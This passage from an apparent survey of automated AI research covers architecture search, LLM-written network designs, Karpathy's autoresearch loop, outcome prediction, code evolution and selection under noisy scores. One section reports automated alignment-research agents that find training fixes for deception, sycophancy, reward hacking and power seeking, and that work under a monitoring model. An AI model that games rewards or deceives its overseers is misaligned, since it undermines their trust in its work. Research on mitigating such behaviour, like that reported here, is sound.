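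Real and colleagues suggest that discarding the oldest network, rather than the worst, prevents one that scores well by luck from staying in the population for the whole search and producing many offspring. Every network is soon discarded, so a design survives only by being copied and retrained, which means it has to score well repeatedly.

The case for gradients is weaker. DARTS did well in the search space its developers designed, but in a comparison reproduced in *LM-Searcher* (2025), it chose networks with a test accuracy of only 54.30 per cent on CIFAR-10, while other methods reached about 94. This is probably because DARTS computes its gradients on a network that blends the candidate operations, and the network left after it drops most of them can behave quite differently. Gradient descent in the outer loop is possible, but DARTS had to replace the real problem with a smooth one, and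 a change that improves the blended network can make the final network worse.

Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, compared random search with efficient guided methods on a series of increasingly large and difficult search spaces for recognising images and objects. Results varied by problem, but the guided methods did substantially better than random search on some large, realistic tasks.

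### Language models as designers

Newer systems let a language model write the code for a network, so they no longer need a fixed menu of operations. The best-known is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues used in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) to design variants of linear attention. Linear attention replaces the mechanism that lets a language model relate each word to the others, and it needs less computation. In ASI-Arch, one language model proposes a design and writes the code, and other components train the network, analyse the result and store the lessons. The proposing model also gets relevant extracts from a library that the researchers compiled from about 100 papers.

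ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on small models, and 1,350 of the designs, or 76 per cent, beat the human-designed DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at a larger size and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. These five averaged between 51.11 and 52.01 per cent on 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor.

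Xu and colleagues report no random baseline, so these numbers do not show how much the guidance contributed. A hit rate of 76 per cent could mean that the proposals were well informed, or that DeltaNet was easy to improve at small scale. The most successful designs mostly added gates and convolutions, which were already well known. Random combinations of the components in the library would have been a useful comparison.

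The number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost in a straight line as the experiments went on, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that more computing power reliably produces more discoveries. But a proposer that learned nothing would also produce a straight line, because the standard to beat stayed the same and a constant hit rate adds successes at a steady pace. The rankings also look as unstable as those in older searches. Among the 105 designs, the one with the highest test score at the small size, 40.69, scored 43.38 at the larger size. The top design at the larger size scored 44.58, but had scored only 37.03 at the small size.

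The ASI-Arch paper compares its system with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system in which a language model also proposes the changes. With the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch lowered DeltaNet's loss by 6.4 per cent and OpenEvolve lowered it by 0.9 per cent. But 37.4 per cent of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a usable design, compared with 8.3 per cent of OpenEvolve's. ASI-Arch's result was therefore the best of about 45 designs and OpenEvolve's the best of about 10, so some of the difference probably comes from the number of candidates.

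*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends this approach to training data and training algorithms. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a system that needed only 63 evaluations to find a design better than three recent ones, including the one it started from, and the advantage held at 1.3 billion weights. These results show that the design is good, but not whether 63 random changes to the same starting point would have found something similar.

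*AutoMem* (2026) includes a random baseline. It uses a language model to design memory systems, which determine what an AI agent stores from earlier work and how the agent retrieves it. On GAIA, a test for AI assistants, an agent with no memory system scored 65.0. Most of the ten random designs made the agent worse, and the best reached 69.7, below the guided search's score. Good designs seem to be rarer here than in the old cell-based spaces, so guided search has more room to improve on random search. But ten draws have only a 65 per cent chance of including a design from the best tenth, so this baseline has the same weakness as those in the ENAS and DARTS papers.

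*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates designing a search space from searching it. A language model first develops a network over as many as 160 trials, then divides it into up to 20 slots with up to eight alternatives for each. A conventional algorithm then searches the combinations. Evolution and random search each won three of the six tasks.

The search space made far more difference than the search algorithm. On CIFARTile, a task with tiled photographs, 160 random trials in the language model's space led to an error of 11.28 per cent, compared with 69.10 per cent after 1,000 random trials in einspace. Most of that advantage existed before the random search began, since the language model's own network already had an error of 11.20 per cent. The language model's first network was much worse, with an error of 69.64 per cent, and 160 trials of adjusting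 only the training settings reduced this only to 57.23 per cent.

The tie between random search and evolution here means that evolution added little within that space. It does not mean that informed search is impossible, because a language model's informed search had produced the space. The 2019 results have the same limit, except that human experts supplied the knowledge. Jeong and colleagues' experiment leaves unclear how the language model got from 69.64 to 11.20. It may have learned from its failures, but they describe each of its proposals as close to an independent sample, so it may instead have made 160 educated guesses and kept the best.

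## How language models decide which changes to try

Training on programs and papers may make a language model's proposals better than chance before any experiment returns a score. The size of this advantage is hard to measure because the share of proposals that help also depends on how much the program can still be improved.

### Repairing a broken program

Genetic programming, the older way of evolving code, changes programs at random. Programmers often change several lines together for a single reason, but random changes almost never produce such coordinated edits. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues replaced the random changes with a small language model trained on edits programmers had made to code on GitHub. Given a program and a short message describing an edit, the model writes the edit.

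The comparison used a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by 2, with up to five bugs inserted. The first four bugs each misnamed a variable, and the fifth changed the divisor from 2 to 3. Each method had to fix all the bugs in a single edit.

The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and none of 100,000 mutations repaired all five. Independent guesses produce this pattern, because a mutation that had a 1 in 10 chance of repairing any one bug would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of repairing five at once. The language model's success rate dropped only when the fifth bug was added, which was a different kind of mistake from the other four, and the model still sometimes repaired all five.

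Selection would not have made random mutation work here. A search can fix bugs one at a time only if each fix improves the score, and a Python function with four misnamed variables still fails after three of them are fixed.

The language model was given a one-sentence description of what the function should do and the message "Fixed bugs", neither of which random mutation could use. But Lehman and colleagues improved random mutation's chances by restricting it to the kind of swap that would repair these bugs. The experiment shows that knowledge can remove the penalty for needing several changes at once, at least when the right answer is a textbook function.

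### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published autoresearch, a small program that lets a language model agent improve the training of a much smaller language model. A person writes the agent's instructions in a plain text file. The agent may edit only one file, about 630 lines of Python that contain the network, the optimiser and the training loop. It cannot change the code that prepares the data and computes the score.

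The agent makes a change, trains the small model for exactly five minutes, and reads a single score, validation bits per byte. This is the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text held back from training. If the score falls, the change is an improvement, so the agent saves it and builds on it. Otherwise, the agent goes back to the previous version. According to Karpathy's announcement, quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the saved changes accumulate on a separate branch of the code.

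This is the one-parent, one-mutant strategy from the round bowl, except for the source of the changes. Because the time limit is fixed at five minutes, a change that makes the network learn more from each example but run more slowly counts as an improvement only if the extra learning outweighs the slowdown within that time.

Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on nanochat, his compact code for training a chatbot, using a 12-layer model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which he then applied together to a 24-layer model. According to Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026), which summarises his post of 9 March, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 11 per cent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

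gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) stresses that the gains added up and carried over to the larger model, when tricks that work on small models often fail on bigger ones. The transfer also makes it unlikely that the agent had mostly kept lucky scores. One of the 20 changes fixed an oversight. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, explains that one component, the value embeddings, had no regularisation (a restraint that stops weights from fitting the training data too closely), and that the people who wrote the code had missed this.

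### What a hit rate of 1 in 35 means

Twenty successes in 700 trials is a hit rate of 1 in 35, or just under 3 per cent. If random changes to the same code have a lower hit rate, the difference can be expressed in bits, as with the shortlist of edits earlier:

bits = log₂(agent's hit rate / blind hit rate)

The blind hit rates in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Assumed blind hit rate | Agent's advantage | Bits of knowledge per proposal | Blind trials needed for 20 improvements |
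|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.9 times | 1.5 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29 times | 4.8 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 286 times | 8.2 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 29,000 times | 14.8 | 20 million |

Running 20,000 five-minute trials on one processor would take about ten weeks, and 200,000 would take almost two years. Some of these bits may have come from the results of the agent's earlier trials rather than from prior knowledge.

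The closest row depends on what "random" means. Nearly all random changes to the characters of a Python file would make it crash, so the blind hit rate might be far below one in a million, though each failure would take seconds rather than five minutes. Random changes to numerical settings, such as the step size, are much more likely to help, as on the round bowl. If even 1 in 10 random changes to nanochat's settings had helped, the agent's hit rate would have been worse than chance. A rate that high seems unlikely for code that Karpathy had already tuned carefully, but only testing random changes on the same file could settle it.

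How often a model's changes succeed depends as much on the starting point as on the model proposing them. VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI* describes another user's overnight run on a Mac Mini, in which 7 of 35 experiments succeeded. That success rate was seven times Karpathy's, probably because the default settings suited a small desktop computer badly and left more to fix.

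Hit rates also ignore the size of the gains, so a cautious proposer can have a high hit rate and still make slow progress. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several proposers suggest changes to recipes for training small language models, then ran the training. On standard models that write text one word after another, 52.5 per cent of the proposals from GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made the result worse. When GPT-6 Sol could read 300 records of earlier experiments, this fell to 29.6 per cent, but the average gain barely changed. A smaller model that Lin and colleagues had trained specifically to propose improvements made the result worse 39.2 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-6 Sol with the records, but its average gain was almost three times as large.

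Some critics said Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning and design of machine-learning systems, which companies such as Google and Microsoft had used for years. Karpathy replied that earlier architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch has "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments", with access to the internet (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*).

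The critics are right that the loop is ordinary selection, but Karpathy has a good case on the search space. Experts had filled the older search spaces with reasonable options, whereas almost no arbitrary Python edit is reasonable, so a proposer needs knowledge to find one that is. It is harder to tell from this run whether the agent learned from its earlier experiments. Researchers have since compared autoresearch with classical optimisers.

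### Telling good ideas from bad before testing them

If a model's knowledge makes its proposals better, the model should also be able to predict which of two ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this with pairs of methods that had been compared in the same conference paper. They gave a language model a description of each method and had it predict which would do better on most of the paper's benchmarks. To rule out a bias towards whichever method was listed first, they tested each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent predictions as wrong.

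GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, picked the winning idea in 51.9 per cent of 1,585 pairs, and other leading models of the time were also close to chance. After further training on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 got 77 per cent right on papers published after its original training data ended. Its accuracy was nearly the same whether the newer idea won or lost, which suggests that it had not simply learned to favour newer methods, which usually win in the papers that introduce them.

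On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 64.4 per cent right, compared with 48.9 per cent for majority votes among five specialists, a difference of only seven pairs. In the most demanding test, which used 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and their baselines, the system got 21 right (63.6 per cent). Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence about new ideas.

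Later models predict results better than chance without special training. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), one model picked the better of two machine-learning programs 61.5 per cent of the time, and another did so 58.8 per cent of the time. Always choosing the more complex program would have been right 50.8 per cent of the time. Special training still helps smaller models. After such training, they matched or beat leading models in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026).

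*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative successor. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs that had middling scores on eight past machine-learning competitions. The models were told to propose half the changes to improve the score, and the other half to look reasonable but worsen it.

| Proposer | Score rose when asked to improve it | Score rose when asked to worsen it |
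|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 27% |

This comparison comes close to testing Sober's "because", meaning whether changes are proposed because they would help. The proposer and the starting programs are the same in both columns, and only the aim differs. Fable 5.1's high hit rate therefore can't be due only to easy programs on which most plausible changes help. Which changes it proposed depended heavily on whether they would help, so its proposals were far from blind. Kimi K3's proposals also depended on whether they would help, but much less.

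Five models then predicted the score after each change. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues calculate that, if gains follow a bell curve, the idea it ranks highest will on average have √0.49, or 70 per cent, of the best idea's advantage over a typical one. With 16 candidates, the best should be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the one ranked highest should be about 1.24 above. To do as well without predictions, a researcher would have to run five or six randomly chosen candidates and keep the best. Running only the top-ranked candidate therefore avoids four or five experiments, although these were small tasks with runs of at most 15 minutes.

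The benefit looks smaller inside a working agent. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a model that predicts which candidate to run. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to read recent papers, propose five follow-up experiments each time and rank them. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results. The proposers' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the experiment the model had written first. One reason may be that a model has already used much of its knowledge to write the proposals by the time it ranks them.

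### Agents that begin with a literature review

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are agents built on its Claude models to find ways to make other models behave better, draw explicitly on past papers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an early study in which the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising published methods and recovered 23 per cent of the performance lost by using the weaker teacher. After another five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents recovered 97 per cent, for about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents had started from deliberately vague directions, and the gain later disappeared in production.

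In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Four agents first search the literature and write a shared survey. Five others then work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up the top-ranked one as a short paper with at least five references. If a monitoring model approves the code, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes and a separate program scores it.

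The agents found an improvement for each of the ten behaviours, and every improvement held up on a benchmark they had not seen. Each search tried between 44 and 221 methods. The best closed 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but only 26 per cent for sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods and take the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. In a fairer comparison, with 30 runs of each kind, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

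Most of the proposals were variations on published methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as in a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The agents could use scores to choose between known approaches, and on two behaviours they switched to preference optimisation once it had worked better.

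When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from the sycophancy search, the best method closed 20.7 per cent of the gap instead of 29.4 per cent. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. They ran each version only once, so this is suggestive at best, but the drop is consistent with the review supplying useful knowledge before the first trial.

### Near and far from past work

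Relying on the literature has the same drawback that Campbell saw in Logic Theorist's rule, because it leaves out most of the search space. In Kanke's experiment, 44 per cent of the proposals appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone, and only 5 per cent opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same experiment. (Whether agents can invent new methods is a separate question.)

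Results from past work can also be misleading in a new setting. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving Muon, a method for updating a network's weights. Adding a form of Muon had improved several training recipes, so a simple predictor that looked up similar past experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte on nanochat. But nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. A language model given nanochat's recipe but no past records predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

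Language models are better than a simple lookup at judging whether a past result applies. Across five recipes for training small language models, Wang and colleagues measured how well predicted rankings of changes matched the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The language model averaged 0.63 with no records and 0.73 with records from the other four recipes, compared with 0.36 for the lookup. All five recipes were for models of 100 to 190 million weights that learn in much the same way, so the test only covered transfer between similar recipes.

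Predictions can fail completely for designs that differ more from the training data. In 2022, Lehman and colleagues trained a model to predict how well simulated walking robots would perform. For robots descended from a starting design that was missing from its training data, the correlation between predicted and real performance was 0.08. That model was small and old, but Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-6 Sol.

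In one study, GPT-6 Sol predicted the results of proposed changes, with 100 real experiments to refer to, and another model was trained to make proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highly. At first, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72 per cent of the time. As training changed the proposals, its accuracy fell to 37 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This happened partly because the new proposals were less like the 100 experiments, and partly because the training rewarded any proposal that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that a change to nanochat's optimiser would help, but it did harm.

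A second version of the experiment periodically ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added their real results to the records. It used 136 more training runs in total, and GPT-6 Sol's final accuracy was 61 per cent.

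## What selecting the best programs adds to repeated sampling

The simplest way to search for programs with a language model is to ask it for many and keep the best. Code evolution also gives the better programs back to the model, so that later proposals build on them. In several comparisons on equal budgets, this extra selection has added surprisingly little.

### How code evolution works

The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores any candidate program. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and a few others for inspiration from an archive, then shows them to a language model with their scores. The model writes an edit to the parent. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, scores it and stores it in the archive if the result is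 promising.

If the top-scoring program were always the parent, the search could produce only variations on one idea, so the archive has to preserve variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains one technique, which sorts programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind. Another technique divides the programs into "islands", populations that evolve mostly separately.

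Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on a method that needs 49. They also used it to speed up a calculation in the training of Google's language model Gemini, and this cut total training time by 1 per cent.

The matrix result combined both kinds of search. AlphaEvolve used evolution to improve a program that looked for multiplication methods by gradient descent, and the changes to that program took 15 mutations.

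Other developers have since built similar systems. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The Japanese company Sakana AI designed ShinkaEvolve to need fewer samples, partly by rejecting programs that are too similar to earlier ones.

### The same budget without selection

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. The first, independent sampling, repeatedly gives a language model the same prompt and keeps the best program. The second asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and adds them to the prompt for the next 20. It does this for ten rounds and then starts afresh. Both methods use scores only to pick the final program, not to choose which programs to build on.

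Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. In one, a program has to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

| Problem | Better score | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling with random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
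| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
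| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sampling with random examples won on four, tied on two and lost on three. Sampling with examples therefore looks about as good as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling somewhat worse. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a few of these results might change on a second run. They first adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings, because it was not competitive with its defaults.

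These results count against the need for selection, but they do not show that blind search works. The language model's programs are informed by a description of the problem and by extensive knowledge of numerical optimisation in the model, so they are far more likely to be useful than random programs. In the random architecture searches of 2019, experts had put the knowledge into the search space, whereas here much of it was in the language model. Unlike biological evolution, which combines blind variation with strong selection, independent sampling uses informed variation and no selection until the final choice.

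The second method is harder to classify because the model sees the scores of the three example programs. Although the examples are chosen at random, the model might use their scores to work out what to try next. Giving it false scores would show whether it does.

### When starting over is not enough

The kissing number problem is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593. None of the $20 searches found an arrangement of more than 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so this comparison alone cannot show that selection produced the better result.

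Novikov and colleagues tested the effect of selection more directly on kissing numbers and matrix multiplication. They switched evolution off by giving the language model the same starting program every time. Averaged over three runs, the results on both tasks were clearly worse than those of the full system with the same computing power. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when they used only a small language model or removed background information from the prompt, so the quality of the proposals mattered too.

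Always starting over from the original program can fail when a good program needs several improvements. Suppose it needs three, and each proposal has a one-in-ten chance of making the next one. A search that keeps each improvement needs about 30 trials, while one that always starts over must get all three in a single proposal, which takes about 1,000 trials if the improvements are independent. For 15 improvements, the figures would be about 150 and a quadrillion. The gap disappears if the model can write all the improvements at once, as Lehman and colleagues' model sometimes did when it repaired five bugs together.

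The two sets of experiments may disagree partly because AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models, while Gideoni and colleagues sampled from the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may need fewer steps to write a good program. Also, when AlphaEvolve's developers switched evolution off, they removed both the reuse of earlier programs and the preference for high-scoring ones together. Sampling with random examples, which keeps only the reuse, beat independent sampling on four of the nine problems, lost on two and tied on three, so reuse may help a little even without selection.

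### Changing the problem instead of the search

Every method in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison reached 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, the same score as AlphaEvolve. The problem is how tightly a function and its Fourier transform (the function rewritten as a mixture of waves) can both be confined. Researchers usually build the function from a few standard polynomials and search for the best coefficients.

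In AlphaEvolve's version of the problem, a program had only three coefficients to choose. Gideoni and colleagues rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowed seven coefficients, so that the search covered more functions. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. Changing the formulation lowered the record by a further 0.0039, about 20 times AlphaEvolve's improvement of 0.0002.

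With only three numbers to adjust, any reasonable search can probably get close to the best answer, so a better search can add little. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated only one problem, and the gain may not be as large on others. But the same effect appeared in architecture search, where the choice of search space mattered more than the search algorithm.

Hints in the prompt can also replace search. When Gideoni and colleagues gave the model a function that calculates the largest possible radii for a given set of circle centres, drawing 1,000 independent samples was enough to match ShinkaEvolve's best packing, which scored 2.63598. A bad hint can make search less reliable. ShinkaEvolve found that packing in all three runs that began with tiny circles in fixed positions, but in only one of three that began with circles arranged in rings.

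People supplied the better formulation in this case, and they also do much of the work of formulating problems for AlphaEvolve. Mathematicians including Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it improved and advised on how to present them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months working out which constraints and scoring rules would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Gideoni and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that a code-evolution system could in principle reformulate its own problem, but that nobody had seen one do so.

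### What the edits changed

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined how searches found their improvements, which final scores do not show. It used EvoTrace, a collection of 121 runs from four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The runs covered six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems, and each run lasted 100 rounds.

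A language model labelled each of roughly 10,500 edits with one or more of nine types. The most common type was a change to numerical settings. Three rarer types were more likely to raise the score:

| Type of edit | Number of edits | Odds of raising the score, relative to other edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an outside library | 104 | 3.58 times |
| Making the code faster | 464 | 1.61 times |
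| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1,075 | 1.55 times |

The first row is the least reliable, because it is based on about 1 per cent of the edits and its labels were the only ones that failed a check against a human's labels. Most edits had more than one label, so an edit that added a library often changed the algorithm too. In the clearest example, ShinkaEvolve's language model imported two libraries, JAX and Optax, and wrote a program that used them for gradient descent. The score rose by 0.991, but the parent program contained only a placeholder comment, so much of that gain probably came from having a working program at all.

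To find out how much of the progress was only tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned numbers in them without changing their structure. One call to a language model picked out up to eight numbers in each program, with a median of six, and a sensible range for each. Bayesian optimisation then tuned these numbers in 24 trials. This standard method tries a few random settings, fits a statistical model to the scores, and uses the model to choose the next settings.

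Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. Pelleriti and colleagues compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the whole evolutionary run, and 13 matched or beat it. On one geometry problem, 100 rounds of evolution reached 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run reached 0.886.

Evolution had found the structure of these programs, so 24 trials could not have replaced the whole search. But on the mathematical problems they could often replace its later part. This is less surprising given the earlier calculation for a round bowl, where even blind mutation of six adjustable numbers would halve the distance to the optimum in about 20 trials. An evolutionary system that edits code has to find those numbers among everything else it could change.

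The systems also kept restoring code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30 per cent of added lines restored something that an earlier edit in the same line of descent had deleted. In one run, the language model deleted the setting "cooling_rate = 0.99992", restored it within five rounds, then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines rose as the search went on in 118 of the 121 runs.

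Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as comments and blank space. Restoring a line can be sensible when deleting it was a mistake, but a search that keeps trying the same few settings learns little from its past trials. Bayesian optimisation avoids much of this repetition by recording every setting and score.

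Of the about 100 edits in each run, the winning program's line of descent typically contained only six on the mathematical problems and four on the programming problems. Selection therefore accumulated few edits, which may help explain why methods without it can do about as well.

### Better selection or better edits

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, separated the choice of which program to edit from the instructions for editing it. They used 22 contests from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past competitions on the machine-learning site Kaggle, and measured how often an agent would have won a medal. They started with AIDE, an agent that normally works on the best program so far. Replacing this greedy rule with tree search or evolution, while keeping AIDE's editing instructions, made almost no difference to the medal rate.

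They then rewrote the instructions to ask for simple ideas first and more complicated ones later, show the model only earlier attempts that had branched from the same program, and encourage it to reason for longer. With the same greedy rule, the share of attempts that won a medal rose from 39.8 to 45.5 per cent. Tree search with the new instructions reached 47.7 per cent. Better edits therefore added almost six points and better selection about two more, though results on this benchmark vary a lot between runs.

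This experiment compared different ways of selecting, because even AIDE's greedy rule always selects the best program. Gideoni and colleagues tested AIDE against their baselines on ten Kaggle contests. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only three, and sampling with random examples did so on six. Programs for these contests almost never ran at the first attempt, so both baselines also needed feedback to get a program working, through a loop in which the model read the error messages and fixed the code.

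More recent evidence supports selection more strongly, at least in its simplest form. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, all using GPT-5.4, with 100 trials per run. It measured improvement as a share of the full range of possible scores. Karpathy's autoresearch loop, which keeps a change only if the score improves, averaged 0.192. The best tree search averaged 0.193, and OpenEvolve, which keeps an archive of varied programs, averaged 0.151. The AI Scientist v1, which develops each idea without learning from the others, averaged 0.132.

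That last figure suggests that carrying gains from one idea to the next helps, but the agents differ in other ways, and another tree search also scored 0.132. When Zou and colleagues afterwards grouped the tasks by how often small changes helped, autoresearch came first where they often did and sixth where they rarely did. One agent began like autoresearch but explored several branches once progress stalled, and it averaged 0.208. This makes sense because a greedy search discards every change that does not help immediately, including those that would have led to gains later.

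The details of the search can matter in code evolution too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Guided search has also produced better training recipes than taking the best of many independent proposals, and this task is closer to AI research than circle packing is.

### Selecting for luck

Selection can hurt results when scores are noisy, because the top-scoring program often scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with scaffolds, which are programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer a question. They used ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS, and independent sampling to each design scaffolds for a small OpenAI model to solve problems from AIME, a mathematics contest.

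Each scaffold answered the 30 questions of the 2024 contest three times, and each search kept the scaffold that did best. On the 2025 contest, the chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than ten points. Some of this drop was probably because the 2025 questions were harder, but a simple majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer after asking it the same question several times, lost only about five points. The majority vote also did better on the 2025 questions than any of the chosen scaffolds.

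Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the random variation in a scaffold's accuracy to half a percentage point takes more than 60 answers per question. With three answers per question, the variation would be at least 2.2 points. If a search tested 50 equally good scaffolds, the luckiest would look about five points better than it was. With 1,000 scaffolds, this error would grow to about seven points. In an evolutionary search, a lucky program can also become a parent, which is why Real and colleagues discarded their oldest networks.

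Toledo and colleagues found the same problem in the Kaggle contests. Their agents chose a final program by its score on validation data. Choosing by the hidden test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. No contestant can do this, but the gain shows that the agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores, and counting whichever did best on the test, recovered about ten points.

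The programming contests in EvoTrace also have hidden tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on these tests and found that in nine runs the final program did worse than the starting one, although its public score had improved. On one contest problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

The obvious remedy is to retest the most promising candidates before choosing between them. When Gideoni and colleagues added this step to independent sampling, they found a scaffold that did better on the 2025 questions, but it only tied with a majority vote over ten answers, which needs no search.

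## Whether experimental results show where to go next

Gradient descent uses each error to calculate which way to move. Language models that do research have no such calculation, but they can read their results and try to work out what to change. They do this well when the results contain facts they lacked. When the only feedback is a score, older statistical methods have mostly been better at finding a direction.

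### Written criticism as a gradient

A prompt is the text that tells a language model how to do a task. Because it is made of words, it has no gradient in the mathematical sense. Some methods for improving prompts use a written substitute, which researchers call a textual gradient. After the model answers a question, a language model compares the answer with the correct one and describes how it should have been different. It then describes how the prompt would have to change to produce that better answer, and rewrites the prompt.

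These steps imitate backpropagation, which first computes how the loss depends on a network's output and then how that output depends on each weight. In a system with several prompts in a row, the criticism passes from the last prompt back to the first.

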